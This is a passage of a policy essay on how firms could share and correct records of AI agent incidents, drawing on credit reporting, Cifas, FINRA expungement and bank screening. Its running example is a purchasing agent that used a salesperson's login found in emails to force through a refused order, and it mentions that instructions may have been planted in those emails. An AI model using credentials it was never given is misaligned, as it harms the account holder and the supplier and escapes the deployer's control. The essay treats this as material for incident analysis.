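| Protected data pooled within each country | About 60% | Similar to cross-border pooling |
| Protected data pooled across borders | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools, with federated learning across borders | 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning only | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

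Comparing the other rows with the first exaggerates the benefit of pooling, because those rows also use better detection models. Machine learning at single banks already found more than twice as many launderers as the ordinary rules did. The best model found about 80% of launderers on unprotected cross-border data. Privacy protection lowered that by roughly five percentage points, which looks modest by comparison.

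Real criminals may be harder to find than the simulated ones used in testing. The BIS Innovation Hub concluded that real-world trials were essential, and in July 2025 it began a second phase to prepare them. In the first phase, it also identified ways the protections could fail: someone with the decryption key could identify customers again, someone with outside information could overcome the added noise, and an attacker might reconstruct data from the model changes shared in federated learning. The first phase did not test private set intersection.

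Aurora's methods also work better on payments than on traces. Every payment has the same few fields, such as an amount and two accounts. Members could hash or compare the logins and server names in a trace, but the emails and reasoning are free text that somebody has to redact.

### Redacting the purchasing agent's trace

The retailer could share this version of its trace with other members:

| Part of the trace | What other members see | What investigators lose |
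|---|---|---|
| Buyer's request | "Make sure the order goes through tonight", from "buyer A" | Whether the same buyer gave instructions in other incidents |
| Emails | A description of the one that contained the login, and a count of the rest | Any planted instructions in the emails |
| Username | A keyed hash and its form, such as "initial and surname" | Little, if the form is there |
| Password | Nothing | Whether other systems use the same password |
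| Reasoning | The passages about the refused order and the login, with job titles in place of names | Earlier reasoning that may show where the plan began |
| Tool calls | Their order, type and error messages, without session codes | The ability to replay the session exactly |
| Times | Minutes since the refused order | The ability to match events with other companies' logs |
| Web pages | Addresses, without search terms or personal codes | The exact page, if it depended on the part removed |
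| Other retailers' prices | "Prices of three retailers" | Nothing that bears on the cause |
| Model and software versions | Everything | Nothing |

The form of the username helps investigators judge the agent's mistake. An agent might reasonably assume that a login called "orders" is a shared account, but "j.martin" plainly belongs to a person. Replacing the username with a bare hash would hide that difference. The exact times in the joint entry should go only to investigators, who need them to compare logs.

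Removing the emails harms an investigation the most. An attacker may have planted a message in one of them, and nobody can rule that out by knowing only how many emails there were. The retailer also chooses what to cut, and it would benefit from cutting anything that makes its own instructions look careless.

The retailer can mark the length of every cut and the reason for it, and file a hash of the complete trace with its first report. If investigators later ask for the original, they can hash it again to see whether anyone has altered it since. They could read it at the retailer's offices, as outside researchers did at OpenAI, so that the emails stay there.

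*HRIF.EU reactie aan AMLA* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights in Finance.EU, recommends a similar two-step approach for banks that report suspicions to the authorities. The first report would explain the suspicion and contain only what the reader needs to understand it. Banks would provide account histories and other context on specific request. For the purchasing agent, the retailer would file the redacted version first and release particular emails if investigators explained why they needed them. The retailer should delete the complete trace once the investigation and any dispute over the entry have ended, unless a law requires it to keep the trace longer.

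## Finding and correcting wrong entries

Disputes over entries will probably be common, if credit reporting is any guide. American credit reports are probably the shared records that researchers have checked most carefully. In the best study of them, about one person in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected.

### What the FTC found in 2,968 credit reports

Congress ordered the FTC to measure how accurate credit reports are, and the agency delivered its main results in December 2012. Its researchers invited people at random. The FTC (2011) acknowledged that pilot studies had included too few people with low credit scores, so the main study matched its participants to the public by credit score as well as demographics.

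Each of the 1,001 participants reviewed their credit reports from the three big bureaus with a trained helper, who looked for errors that could affect the person's credit. The researchers encouraged anyone who found an error to dispute it, then fetched the reports again. They counted any resulting change as a confirmed error. FICO, which produces the best-known American credit score, recalculated the person's score.

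| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could affect their credit | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk class | 52 | 5% |

Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that people in the last group had probably faced more expensive credit because of the error. According to the FTC, only about one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

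These figures leave out several kinds of error. Participants could not report mistakes they failed to notice, and had little reason to dispute a mistake in their favour. If a lender wrongly insisted that its entry was right, the study counted no error. But some lenders change an entry whenever someone disputes it, which would make true entries look false. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, raise this problem and note that only 3.9% of the people invited took part. They also warn against confusing the share of people with errors with the share of reports with errors. Each participant had about three reports, and only 2.2% of the reports had an error that put the person in a worse risk class.

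Turner and his colleagues had found a lower rate in their own 2011 study, about 0.5% of reports. The bureaus' trade association funded that work, but part of the gap arose because fewer of the study's participants disputed the errors they found.

There seems to be no newer study of the same quality. Consumer Reports' *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors* describes a 2024 survey of more than 4,000 volunteers. Of those who saw a report, 44% said it contained a mistake and 27% said the mistake concerned an account. People who suspect an error are more likely to volunteer, and nobody checked their answers, so the survey cannot show that reports have become worse. The survey also found that a quarter of those who signed up could not get their reports.

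Complaints are an even poorer measure. The CFPB received 6.6 million in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, and 88% concerned credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). Some came from credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones.

A larger file is more likely to contain an error, even if each entry is reliable. Turner and his colleagues give the example of a person with accounts at ten firms, each of which gets 1% of its customers' records wrong. The chance of at least one error in that person's file is then nearly 10%. A popular AI model could have far more entries. If a shared record held 200 entries about one model, and 2% of entries were wrong, the developer could expect four wrong ones and would need a routine way to correct them.

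### The dispute procedure in American credit law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a way to find an error as well as a way to challenge it:

1. **Notice.** A lender, employer or landlord that turns someone down because of a credit report must say so and name the bureau. The U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* applies this duty even if the report was only part of the reason.
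2. **Access.** The person can then get a free copy of the file by asking within 60 days.
3. **Dispute.** The person tells the bureau what is wrong. In many cases, the person can also go directly to the firm that reported it.
4. **Inquiry.** The bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the reporting firm, with all the relevant information the person sent. The firm must investigate and reply. If it finds a mistake, it must also correct its reports to the other national bureaus.
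5. **Result.** The bureau has 30 days to finish, or up to 45 if the person sends more information along the way. It must correct or delete anything that it finds to be wrong or cannot verify, and tell the person the result within another five business days.

The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* lets a person who loses a dispute add a short statement to their file. If the dispute succeeds, the person can have the bureau notify any recipients they name who got the report in the past six months, or in the past two years for employers. The bureau may restore a deleted item only if the reporting firm certifies that it is accurate, and must tell the person that it has done so.

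Even before any dispute, firms must not report information that they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. But under the U.S. Code, a customer's allegation alone does not give a firm reasonable cause. A bank that reports a missed payment must also tell the customer no later than 30 days after reporting it. These rules are sensible and most would suit an agent record, but the inquiry is the weak point.

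### When a bureau asks the accuser

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. ProPublica (2026) reports that her score fell by about 85 points and that the loan's account manager confirmed she was not responsible for the debt. She disputed the entry twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. When she sent TransUnion the account manager's letter, it replied by postcard that it did not believe the dispute came from her. She sued the three bureaus in January 2026.

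When a customer disputes an entry, the bureau does not have the loan contract, so the easiest thing for it to do is ask the lender whether the entry is right. The easiest thing for the lender to do is compare the entry with its own computer file. If the mistake is in that file, the two will match and the lender will confirm the debt, just as it would if the debt were real. The confirmation is therefore not evidence either way, and somebody has to look at the contract or at what the customer sent.

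Investigating a dispute takes time, and the customer is not the one paying the bureau. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes over 38 million items. If they had examined every item themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each. Software presumably handled most of them, and TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since added staff.

The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025 over its handling of disputed entries. According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the complaint alleges that Experian routinely just forwarded disputes to the reporting firm and adopted its answer, even when Experian had evidence that the firm was unreliable. It also alleges that deleted debts reappeared when a new firm reported them, because Experian did not match them with the deleted versions. Experian denies the allegations, and the case continues. Earlier FTC research found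 reappearing entries for only about 1% of the people whose reports had changed, but the study followed few people.

A bureau that checks disputes carefully should sometimes find that the reporting firm was wrong. When someone complains that they have already disputed an error, the bureau can record in its reply whether it found such a mistake in the original dispute. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows that Equifax was the only one of the three bureaus to record any between January 2024 and June 2025. The other two probably did not keep count, since it is hard to believe that no lender made a mistake.

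Disputes often succeed. In the FTC study, 79% of the people who filed a dispute got some change, though they had help. The FTC reports that of 121 people with unresolved disputes who answered a later survey, 37 had come to accept that the entry was right. The other 84 still thought at least part of it was wrong, and half of them planned to give up.

Pressure from a regulator may also affect how bureaus respond. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of CFPB complaints in the customer's favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025, when the new administration was cutting back the CFPB. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had just agreed to a binding order to improve its dispute process, did not show a similar drop. The CFPB replies that the bureaus used different definitions of relief, and that the total number of complaints they closed with relief rose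 from 1.3 million to 2.1 million. Different definitions make it risky to compare bureaus with each other, but they would explain the fall in a single bureau's rate only if that bureau changed its definition during the year.

Mass-produced disputes are a problem for the bureaus, and AI has made them easier to write. But some of the bureaus' filters are crude. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes software that rejects batches of complaints because they share common phrases, which would also block letters from honest people who used ChatGPT to write them. The operators of an agent record will receive AI-written disputes from the start. They should judge these disputes by whether they identify a particular error and offer evidence, not by their style.

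Consumer Reports (2024) wrote to the bureaus' trade association asking for a right to appeal and for an analysis by the bureau that does not depend on the reporting firm's investigation. Britain already has something close to both for people whom banks list with Cifas.

### A bank customer's ombudsman and a merchant's blacklist

A person who discovers a Cifas entry can get a free copy of it, complain to the member that filed it, and then ask Cifas to review it. If the member is a financial firm, the person can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman asks the firm for the evidence behind the entry and decides whether it met the filing standard, as in the Monese and TSB cases. The ombudsman can order a firm to remove an entry and pay compensation, and the firm must comply if the customer accepts the decision. Small businesses can use the service too. Cifas also has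 members outside finance, but complaints about them generally fall outside the ombudsman's remit.

A shop that can no longer take card payments is in a much weaker position. Mastercard runs a list called MATCH to protect its card network from fraudulent shops (Mastercard, 2025). Acquirers, the companies that process card payments for shops, must check the list before accepting a new shop. They must also add any shop they drop for certain reasons, including fraud, illegal transactions, insolvency and poor card security.

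A listing lasts five years. According to The Green Sheet, a trade magazine for the payments industry, a shop can usually get off the list earlier only if the acquirer listed it by mistake or the shop has fixed the security failings that led to the listing. Mastercard does not check whether a listing is accurate, so the shop has to persuade the acquirer that has just dropped it. One well-known merchant was listed for fraud although there had been no fraud. The acquirer eventually withdrew the listing and admitted that it had ended the contract only to protect its reputation.

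The shop has few statutory rights if the acquirer refuses. If it is a company, it cannot use the dispute procedure in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. An owner whose name is on the list may have rights under European data protection law, but the company generally does not. The shop can sue the acquirer for breach of contract or defamation, but it may not be able to afford a lawsuit without card payments.

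A company listed because of its AI agent would be in a position much more like the merchant's than the bank customer's. American credit law would not help the retailer either, and the ombudsman could not hear a complaint about the lamp supplier's entry, because the supplier is not a financial firm. The supplier might well refuse to withdraw the entry, because admitting a mistake could invite a lawsuit. A large developer would have lawyers and could attract publicity, but most deployers are smaller.

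Until legislators create the missing rights, the record's own rules would have to provide them. Many listed parties will not be members, but English law lets a contract give outsiders rights they can enforce, and American courts recognise a similar principle. SAFE or any other exchange could therefore promise every listed party a fair review and the right to sue if it doesn't get one.

### How brokers clear true complaints from their records

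An easy correction process also helps people remove true entries. American securities brokers have had such a process for years. Customers' complaints about them appear on BrokerCheck, FINRA's register, and a broker can ask arbitrators to have a complaint deleted, which is called expungement.

*Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) identified 6,660 requests to erase allegations from advisors' records between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. The number granted each year rose from 59 in 2015 to 545 in 2018, according to a count by an association of investors' lawyers cited in *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records* (Welsch, 2021).

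Brokers who had complaints removed by arbitrators were later 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If the arbitrators had removed only false complaints, these brokers should have behaved about as well as others. The difference shows that the deleted complaints would have helped investors predict trouble, but it does not prove that any particular complaint was true. A broker who sells risky products, for example, might attract more complaints of every kind, fair and unfair.

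In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied brokers and other financial advisers whose records were still visible. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The figure of 3.3 for brokers whom arbitrators cleared comes from a different sample, so the gap between the two may mean little. Some of the gap could also exist because arbitrators correctly cleared innocent brokers. Even so, the cleared brokers look more like known offenders than like average brokers.

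Deleting an entry may also make later misconduct more likely. FINRA assigned arbitrators at random, and some were more lenient than others, so Honigsberg and Jacob could compare brokers who differed mainly in which arbitrator they got. Those who won expungement were more likely to reoffend than those who were refused, and they had better long-term careers. Perhaps employers supervised them less closely, or the brokers learned that a complaint need not do them much harm.

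The approval rate for expungement requests was high because arbitrators often heard only one side, much as a credit bureau hears mainly from the lender. Many customers had already settled their claims and did not attend the hearing. Some brokers brought the case against their own employer, which often had no reason to oppose it. In October 2023 FINRA changed its rules so that most requests are decided by a randomly chosen panel of three specially trained arbitrators, who must all agree. State regulators can now take part in the hearing. It is too early to know whether brokers with expunged records now behave better.

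An agent record could fail in the same way. Suppose the retailer challenges the entry about its purchasing agent. The supplier has cancelled the order, lost no money and perhaps won the retailer back as a customer. It may not want to spend two days finding old logs to defend an entry that mainly helps its competitors. If the entry were deleted because the supplier didn't respond, as can happen in credit reporting, other suppliers would lose a true warning.

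### A dispute procedure for agent entries

Both failures can be remedied by a reviewer who looks at the original evidence and does not depend on one side's account. The procedure below, which nobody has tried for AI agents, combines this kind of review with the better parts of American credit law and the British complaint route.

**Who can dispute an entry.** An agent cannot own the outcome of a dispute, so a person or company must sign each one and answer for what it says. Several parties may have a reason to:

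| Party | When it may dispute | Evidence it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The entry names its model or suspects the model as a cause | Change logs and reruns of the same model version |
| Deployer | The entry names it or its agent | The trace, the agent's instructions and its permissions |
| User | The entry identifies the user or blames the user's request | The original request, or proof that somebody else used the account |
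| Third party | The entry blames it, reveals its data, or describes harm to it | Access logs, invoices and messages |

Third parties need the right to take part in disputes, partly so that they can oppose corrections. If the retailer asks to delete the entry, the salesperson whose login the agent used and the three other retailers whose prices it opened should be able to object. If thousands of deployers dispute the same entry about a model, the operator can combine their disputes into one case.

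**How a listed party finds out.** The operator should tell the deployer and the developer when somebody files an entry about them, unless telling them would help an attacker. A firm that turns an agent away because of an entry should send the entry's number with the refusal, which software can do automatically. Without the number, the deployer might see only a failed order.

**Evidence to keep.** Members should already have saved their logs and traces when they first suspected an incident. A deployer outside the exchange should save its trace as soon as it hears of the entry. Both sides should file hashes of these records with the operator. The reviewer could then decide even if the supplier lost interest, because the supplier would only have to give the reviewer access to its saved records.

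**How long each step takes.** Thirty days made sense for letters between people and banks, but an agent may ask for access to dozens of systems in a day. If a wrong entry costs the retailer £2,000 a day in refused orders, a 30-day inquiry costs it £60,000. These limits would be demanding but probably workable:

- Within one business day of a dispute, the operator marks the entry as disputed in every search result.
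- Within five business days, the reporting firm gives the reviewer its evidence. If it fails to, the operator stops showing the entry in screening searches until the evidence arrives.
- Within 15 business days, the reviewer decides. One extension of ten days is available if somebody needs to rerun the agent.
- Either side has 30 days to appeal to a panel of three.

Merely filing a dispute should not hide an entry, or every careless deployer would file one.

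The operator should choose a reviewer for each dispute at random from a list of people with the right technical skills, excluding anyone who works for either side or for a competitor of the listed party. Members should pay for reviews through their fees, whoever wins. If there were 100 disputes a year at £2,000 each, 120 members would pay an average of just under £1,700 each per year.

The reviewer can correct the event and the suspected cause separately. If nobody can verify a cause, that field should go back to "not established". If nobody can verify the event, the operator should remove the entry from the screening record. The operator should keep a sealed copy of anything it removes for as long as privacy law allows, so that it is available for audits and appeals.

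Suppose a furniture supplier reports that a retailer's agent tried 40 passwords on the supplier's ordering system one Sunday, citing the agent's valid signature on every attempt. The retailer disputes the entry. The reviewer compares the supplier's log with the retailer's trace and cloud bill, and finds that the agent was not running that day. The attempts came from a server the retailer has never used, so somebody has probably stolen the agent's key. Asking the supplier to confirm its claim would not have revealed the error, because the supplier would have checked the same signatures again and said yes.

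The reviewer keeps the event but changes the listed party from the retailer to "unknown user of a stolen key", so that the retailer isn't punished for someone else's attack. The entry includes the key's identifier so that other suppliers can reject the key, and the retailer gets a new one. Deleting the entry would also clear the retailer, but it would leave other suppliers open to the thief.

**Who hears about the correction.** Under American credit law, the person has to ask for correction notices and name the recipients. If the operator of an agent database logs who reads each record, it can notify all of them without a request. If 31 suppliers read the entry about the 40 passwords, the operator should send all 31 the corrected version within a day. Each supplier should update any copy it has made, reconsider any refusal that relied on the old version, and tell the retailer the result.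 The operator also needs to check new entries against corrected ones, by event as well as by name. Otherwise the furniture supplier's security contractor could report the same Sunday attack a month later, and the retailer would be back on the list.

Disputes will reveal only the errors that somebody has a reason to challenge. A developer is unlikely to complain about an entry that wrongly attributes its model's fault to a deployer, and the deployer may never have seen the evidence that would clear its name. The operator should therefore also check a random sample of entries against the original logs each year. If 5% of entries were wrong, a sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within three percentage points of the true rate. Turner and his colleagues also suggested testing credit reports by planting errors and seeing how many people notice them. An operator could do the same with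 a few consenting members, using entries that no other firm can see.

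## Deciding what firms may do with an entry

Even an accurate entry can do undeserved harm if the firms that read it overreact. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent applies for an account with a curtain supplier, which searches the shared record and finds the entry about the salesperson's login. The curtain supplier has four broad choices:

| Response | What the curtain supplier might do | Cost to the retailer if the entry is wrong or out of date |
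|---|---|---|
| Learn from it | Require a phone code for every staff login | None |
| Look closer | Ask what has changed since the incident, and have a person check the agent's first ten orders | Some delay |
| Limit permissions | Cap the agent's orders at £5,000 unless a human buyer approves them | Extra work, and some lost orders |
| Refuse | Give the agent no account | All its business with this supplier |

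The responses near the top of the table need less evidence than a refusal and may also protect the supplier better. A phone code would probably stop the agent from using someone else's login, which a cap on the agent's own account would not do.

### Cifas's rule against refusing on a match alone

According to Cifas' *Information for Consumers*, a member that finds a match must investigate further and confirm that the applicant's details are correct, rather than reject the application or close the account on the match alone. A careless member could otherwise mistake a victim of identity theft for a fraudster, because Cifas also lists victims for their own protection.

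The rule does not stop a member from refusing someone after investigating. Cifas tells members to interpret entries proportionately, but also according to their "own risk appetite" and the product. A bank could therefore confirm that it has the right person, decide that any fraud entry is too risky, and refuse them.

Some members may not investigate much. In a guest post for Cifas (2018), Nick White, an analyst at the software company TruNarrative, welcomed new rules that let members automatically decline people they consider an immediate fraud risk. These rules are hard to reconcile with the advice to consumers, unless a software check of an applicant's details counts as an investigation. Cifas does not appear to publish how many matches end in refusal, so outsiders cannot tell how often members investigate further.

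The consequences for customers suggest that firms give an entry a lot of weight. *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the consumer group Which?, found that many providers are likely to reject a listed person, who may be unable to get a bank account, a mortgage or a phone contract for up to six years. In a case the Financial Ombudsman Service decided in 2025, a woman learned that NatWest had listed her only after another provider closed her account because of the entry. The ombudsman let the entry stand. In a 2026 case, Monzo had listed a 17-year-old after £165 from a scam passed through his account. His mother said he also lost an account at another bank. The ombudsman found too little evidence that he knew about the scam and ordered Monzo to remove the entry and pay him £200.

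The rule can also make it harder for a wrongly listed person to get compensation. In 2014 Skipton Building Society listed a mortgage applicant for fraud because it could not verify his income. He found out in 2018 and said that other lenders had refused him mortgages and business credit in the meantime. The Financial Ombudsman Service agreed in 2019 that the entry was unfair but awarded him only £1,000, for distress. The ombudsman could not assume that Skipton's entry had caused the other refusals, since an entry "should not lead to an automatic refusal", and there was no evidence of why those lenders had refused him.

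An exchange for agent records could avoid this problem by requiring each member to log what it did after a match, and why. The log would also show whether members were following the rule.

### How American account screening spread beyond fraud

American banks began using account-screening databases to warn each other about fraudulent customers. The two main ones, ChexSystems and Early Warning Services, hold mostly negative information about how people have run their bank accounts. ChexSystems also sells a score that predicts whether a new account will go bad within a year. *Account Screening Consumer Reporting Agencies* (Wu and Plat, 2016) cites a government survey in which over 80% of banks checked such a database before opening an account. About a quarter of banks automatically rejected anyone with a negative report, and half left the decision to a branch manager.

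Most of the people in these databases had not committed fraud. *Bouncing out of the banking system* (Campbell, Martínez-Jerez and Tufano, 2012) reports that banks closed about 30 million accounts between 2001 and 2005 because customers had overdrawn them too often. In a 2008 draft of the study, overdrafts accounted for 97.5% of the closures in ChexSystems and fraud for 2.5%. About 90% of banks and similar institutions reported to the database, so a closure at one bank could keep a person from opening an account at nearly all of them. One bank turned away about 20% of applicants because of earlier account problems.

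A closure also reflects the bank's own practices. Campbell and colleagues compared counties and found more closures where unemployment was higher and where residents were poorer and less educated. Even after accounting for such differences, they found more closures where banks competed harder for customers, probably because these banks accepted riskier customers and later dropped them.

Banks could even create overdrafts by reordering a customer's payments. In an example that Wu and Plat reproduce, a customer with $750 makes ten payments that add up to $893. If the bank processes them in the order they were made, only the last one overdraws the account, and the customer pays one $34 fee. If the bank processes the largest payment first, the customer pays eight fees, totaling $272. The customer made the same payments in both cases but looks much worse in the second.

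These figures are old, and many large American banks have cut overdraft fees since 2021. But a record of agents could easily drift the same way. Members might begin by listing agents that use stolen logins, then add agents that exceed a spending limit, and finally agents that place too many orders on a badly designed website. Readers who see only "negative history" will not be able to tell these agents apart.

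A firm can offer a restricted account instead of refusing one altogether. In 2016 the CFPB urged the 25 largest retail banks to offer accounts designed to prevent overdrafts, which would let banks accept customers who had overdrawn before. The equivalent for an AI agent is an account without the permission that the agent misused.

### The American dispute over "debanking"

Account closures became a national political issue in the US in 2025. On 7 August President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning banks denying people service because of their politics, religion or lawful line of business. The order directed regulators to stop considering "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass a bank. In December the OCC reported preliminary findings that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful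 industries, including firearms and oil, or put them through extra review.

In January 2026 Trump sued JPMorgan Chase for $5 billion over accounts the bank had closed in 2021. The suit also alleged that the bank had put his name on a blacklist that other banks could see. JPMorgan said it does not close accounts for political reasons.

Banks involuntarily closed 6% of the accounts that were open during a one-year period, according to a CFPB estimate cited by Wu and Plat. *Closing the book on account closures* (Trew, 2024), a defense of banks in the American Bankers Association's journal, called involuntary closure "a rare event" and attributed it largely to the national interest in keeping criminals out of the financial system. That may be true of closures for suspicious activity, but not of closures in general.

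The political dispute is mostly about banks' own policies, so it is weak evidence about shared databases. It does show how much trouble a vague reason for refusal can cause. Customers told only that they are "too risky" cannot tell whether the bank suspects a crime or dislikes their politics, and US law forbids banks from revealing that they have reported someone as suspicious. Companies sharing a record of agent misbehavior could reduce such suspicion by using an entry only to guard against the risk it describes. The curtain supplier could cite the login incident to restrict the retailer's agent, but not to drop the retailer because it dislikes the owner.

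### Why most flagged agents may be innocent

Suppose firms run 1,000,000 agents, of which 5,000 (0.5%) misbehave. A good detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 4,500 agents that misbehaved and 9,950 that did not. Only 31% of the flagged agents would have misbehaved.

If every supplier refused flagged agents, they would turn away more than two innocent agents for each guilty one. This policy would do more good than harm only if a wrongful refusal caused less than about 45% of the harm that a correct one prevented.

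The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common misbehavior is, which nobody knows. It would be 83% if 5% of agents misbehaved, but only 4% if 0.05% did.

A flag is much more reliable when a second firm confirms it independently. Suppose another firm checks the flagged agents with an equally accurate method whose errors are independent of the first firm's. It would confirm 90% of the 4,500 true flags, or 4,050, but only 1% of the 9,950 false ones, or about 100. Of the agents flagged by both firms, 98% would have actually misbehaved.

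| Evidence | Misbehaving agents | Innocent agents | Share that misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's flag | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Two independent flags | 4,050 | 100 | 98% |
| Two flags, where the second firm copies the first one time in ten | 4,095 | 1,085 | 79% |
| Two flags, where the second firm always copies the first | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |

Copying does damage even when it is uncommon. In the third row, the second firm copies a tenth of the flags without checking them, and the number of innocent agents with two flags rises more than tenfold.

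Firms can copy each other's entries without intending to deceive anyone. The provider that closed the woman's account because of NatWest's entry had learned nothing new about her. If it had then filed its own entry, a third bank would have seen two entries that seemed to confirm each other. Two firms can also make the same mistake separately, perhaps because they bought the same detection software or because a thief used one agent's stolen key on both their systems. An exchange should therefore ask each reporting firm what evidence it collected itself, and count separate bodies of evidence instead of entries. A member that refuses an agent because of another member's entry should not file that refusal as a new incident.

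An agent flagged by only one firm may still be guilty. For example, an agent that misuses logins only when it finds them in a mailbox may behave perfectly at the next firm. If the second firm caught only 45% of the guilty agents, 95% of agents with two flags would still be guilty, but nearly 60% of misbehaving agents would never get both flags. It would make sense to let members examine an agent more closely or tighten its permissions after one flag, but to require independent confirmation before they refuse it.

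### How long an entry should count

Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, studied the effects of lenders losing access to old but true entries. Bankruptcies must come off credit reports after ten years, regardless of the borrower's recent behavior, so Musto could compare people before and after the removal. The main data came from Experian and covered about 44,000 people with past bankruptcies and 20,000 without.

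Among the former bankrupts, those with the best scores gained the most. On average, they moved ahead of another 19% of the population in the credit rankings, and their credit card limits rose about $1,800 more than the usual trend. *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017) also found higher scores and more card borrowing among 246,000 people after a record of bankruptcy or unpaid debt came off their credit reports.

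The gain in scores in Musto's sample was gone within a year, and by 18 months scores were lower than the original ones predicted, though this timing comes from a group of only 96 people. In the larger sample, people whose bankruptcies had disappeared eventually owed about $8,200 more than their earlier scores and debts predicted, and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concluded that the bankruptcies were still useful information after ten years, and that hiding them led lenders to lend too much.

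This does not settle whether hiding them was a mistake, because Musto measured borrowing and repayment, not the value of a fresh start. He also acknowledged that the prospect of a clean file might encourage people to manage credit carefully beforehand. Bos and Liberman found that when Sweden removed records of past defaults earlier, those people were more likely to have a job and earned more. The effect on jobs may be smaller where employers give less weight to credit records.

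Cifas weighs similar considerations by keeping entries about some people for less time. Entries about suspected fraudsters last six years and entries about victims last two, according to Experian's *Data retention*. Entries about young people can also expire sooner. In a 2026 decision, Quinn noted that an entry about a customer who was 18 at the time would last only three years.

Entries about agents should lose their value much faster than records of bankruptcies, because developers and deployers keep changing the agents. Suppose the chance that a fault is still present halves every three months. An entry that two firms have independently confirmed would start at 98% likely to describe a present danger. After six months the figure would be about 24%, which is enough for a closer look but probably not for a refusal. After a year it would be 6%. A deployer's careless habits may last longer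 than any model version, so an entry about a deployer could reasonably count for longer.

The operator would have to guess these periods at first, but it could later test them by repeating Musto's comparison, which here means checking whether agents whose entries have expired cause more incidents than similar agents that never had an entry. If they do, the entries are expiring too soon, at least for the firms that deal with these agents.

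### Screening, learning, or a short-lived alert

The best argument for a screening record is speed. When a thief is using an agent's stolen key, other suppliers need the key's identifier that day so they can reject the key. A learning record that publishes an anonymous analysis three months later is no use to them.

Screening also puts pressure on careless deployers. If refusals cost the retailer £2,000 a day, spending £10,000 on safer permissions pays for itself in five days. But this works only if suppliers accept the agent again once the retailer has fixed the problem. Wu and Plat criticised some American banks for rejecting people regardless of how much they had overdrawn or whether they had repaid it. A customer in that position has little to gain by repaying. Some excluded deployers would also move to suppliers that never check the record, much as people without bank accounts turn to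 expensive check-cashing shops.

A learning record avoids most wrongful exclusions because nobody uses it to turn agents away. It should also encourage firms to report frankly. If the curtain supplier refuses the retailer an account because of an entry the retailer helped write, the retailer will probably not report the next incident.

One compromise is to show only victims' reports in screening searches and leave out firms' reports about themselves. Bank fraud databases work largely this way. However, victims of agents often know less than victims of bank fraud. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose agents had attacked it.

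Another compromise is an alert that covers one threat and one model version for a short time. In the purchasing case, the operator might send members this: "From 6 to 20 November, agents running this model version with access to a shared mailbox may use logins they find there. Consider requiring a phone code for staff logins." Other suppliers could protect themselves without learning the retailer's name. Cybersecurity companies already exchange warnings that expire, and STIX, a common format for these warnings, has a field for the expiry time.

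The narrow scope limits the cost of a mistake. Suppose 300 deployers run the model with access to a shared mailbox, and the extra checks cost each of them £20 a day. Over two weeks, the checks would cost £84,000. If suppliers refused all 300 deployers for those two weeks, and each deployer lost £2,000 a day, the cost would be £8.4 million. Even if only one supplier in a hundred refused, and the losses were proportionate, the refusals would cost as much as all the extra checks. The operator should therefore state clearly that an alert is not a reason to refuse.

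Short alerts do little about a deployer that has a different accident every month, or one that deliberately uses its agents to steal. Those cases justify a longer entry against the deployer itself, provided that two firms have independent evidence and the deployer has had a chance to answer it. Alerts could also become permanent if the operator kept renewing them out of caution, so each renewal should require a new incident or a new test showing that the fault is still there.

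## Getting firms to report, and measuring whether sharing helps

Other suppliers can receive an alert about shared mailboxes only if somebody reports the first incident, and the retailer has good reasons not to. Rival shops would learn from its mistake without making it themselves, suppliers might refuse its agents, and a regulator might ask questions. Safe harbors reduce only the legal risk, because a customer who reads about an incident can still leave.

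In 2018, Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database, expecting companies and governments to build and share their own collections. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concluded that this had not happened as hoped. Companies are best placed to explain their own failures, but a frank account of a failure would be valuable evidence for anyone suing them. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which record much of the same information without describing anything as harm.

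### When lenders choose to share

Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli published the standard economic model of this choice in 1993. In their model, each bank knows which long-standing residents of its own town are good risks, but only the bank in a newcomer's previous town knows whether that newcomer is one. Sharing is therefore more profitable when many borrowers move, when borrowers differ widely in risk, and when many banks take part. It is less profitable when exchanging records is expensive or when competitors could use the records to win a bank's best customers.

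Suppose a bank earns an extra £20 a year from each of 1,000 reliable customers because other banks cannot tell how reliable they are. It also lends £1,000 each to 100 newcomers, ten of whom never repay. Shared records would save it up to £10,000 on the newcomers but could cost it £20,000 on the regulars, so it does not join. It would join if it had more than 200 newcomers, or if no competitor could enter its town and win over its regulars.

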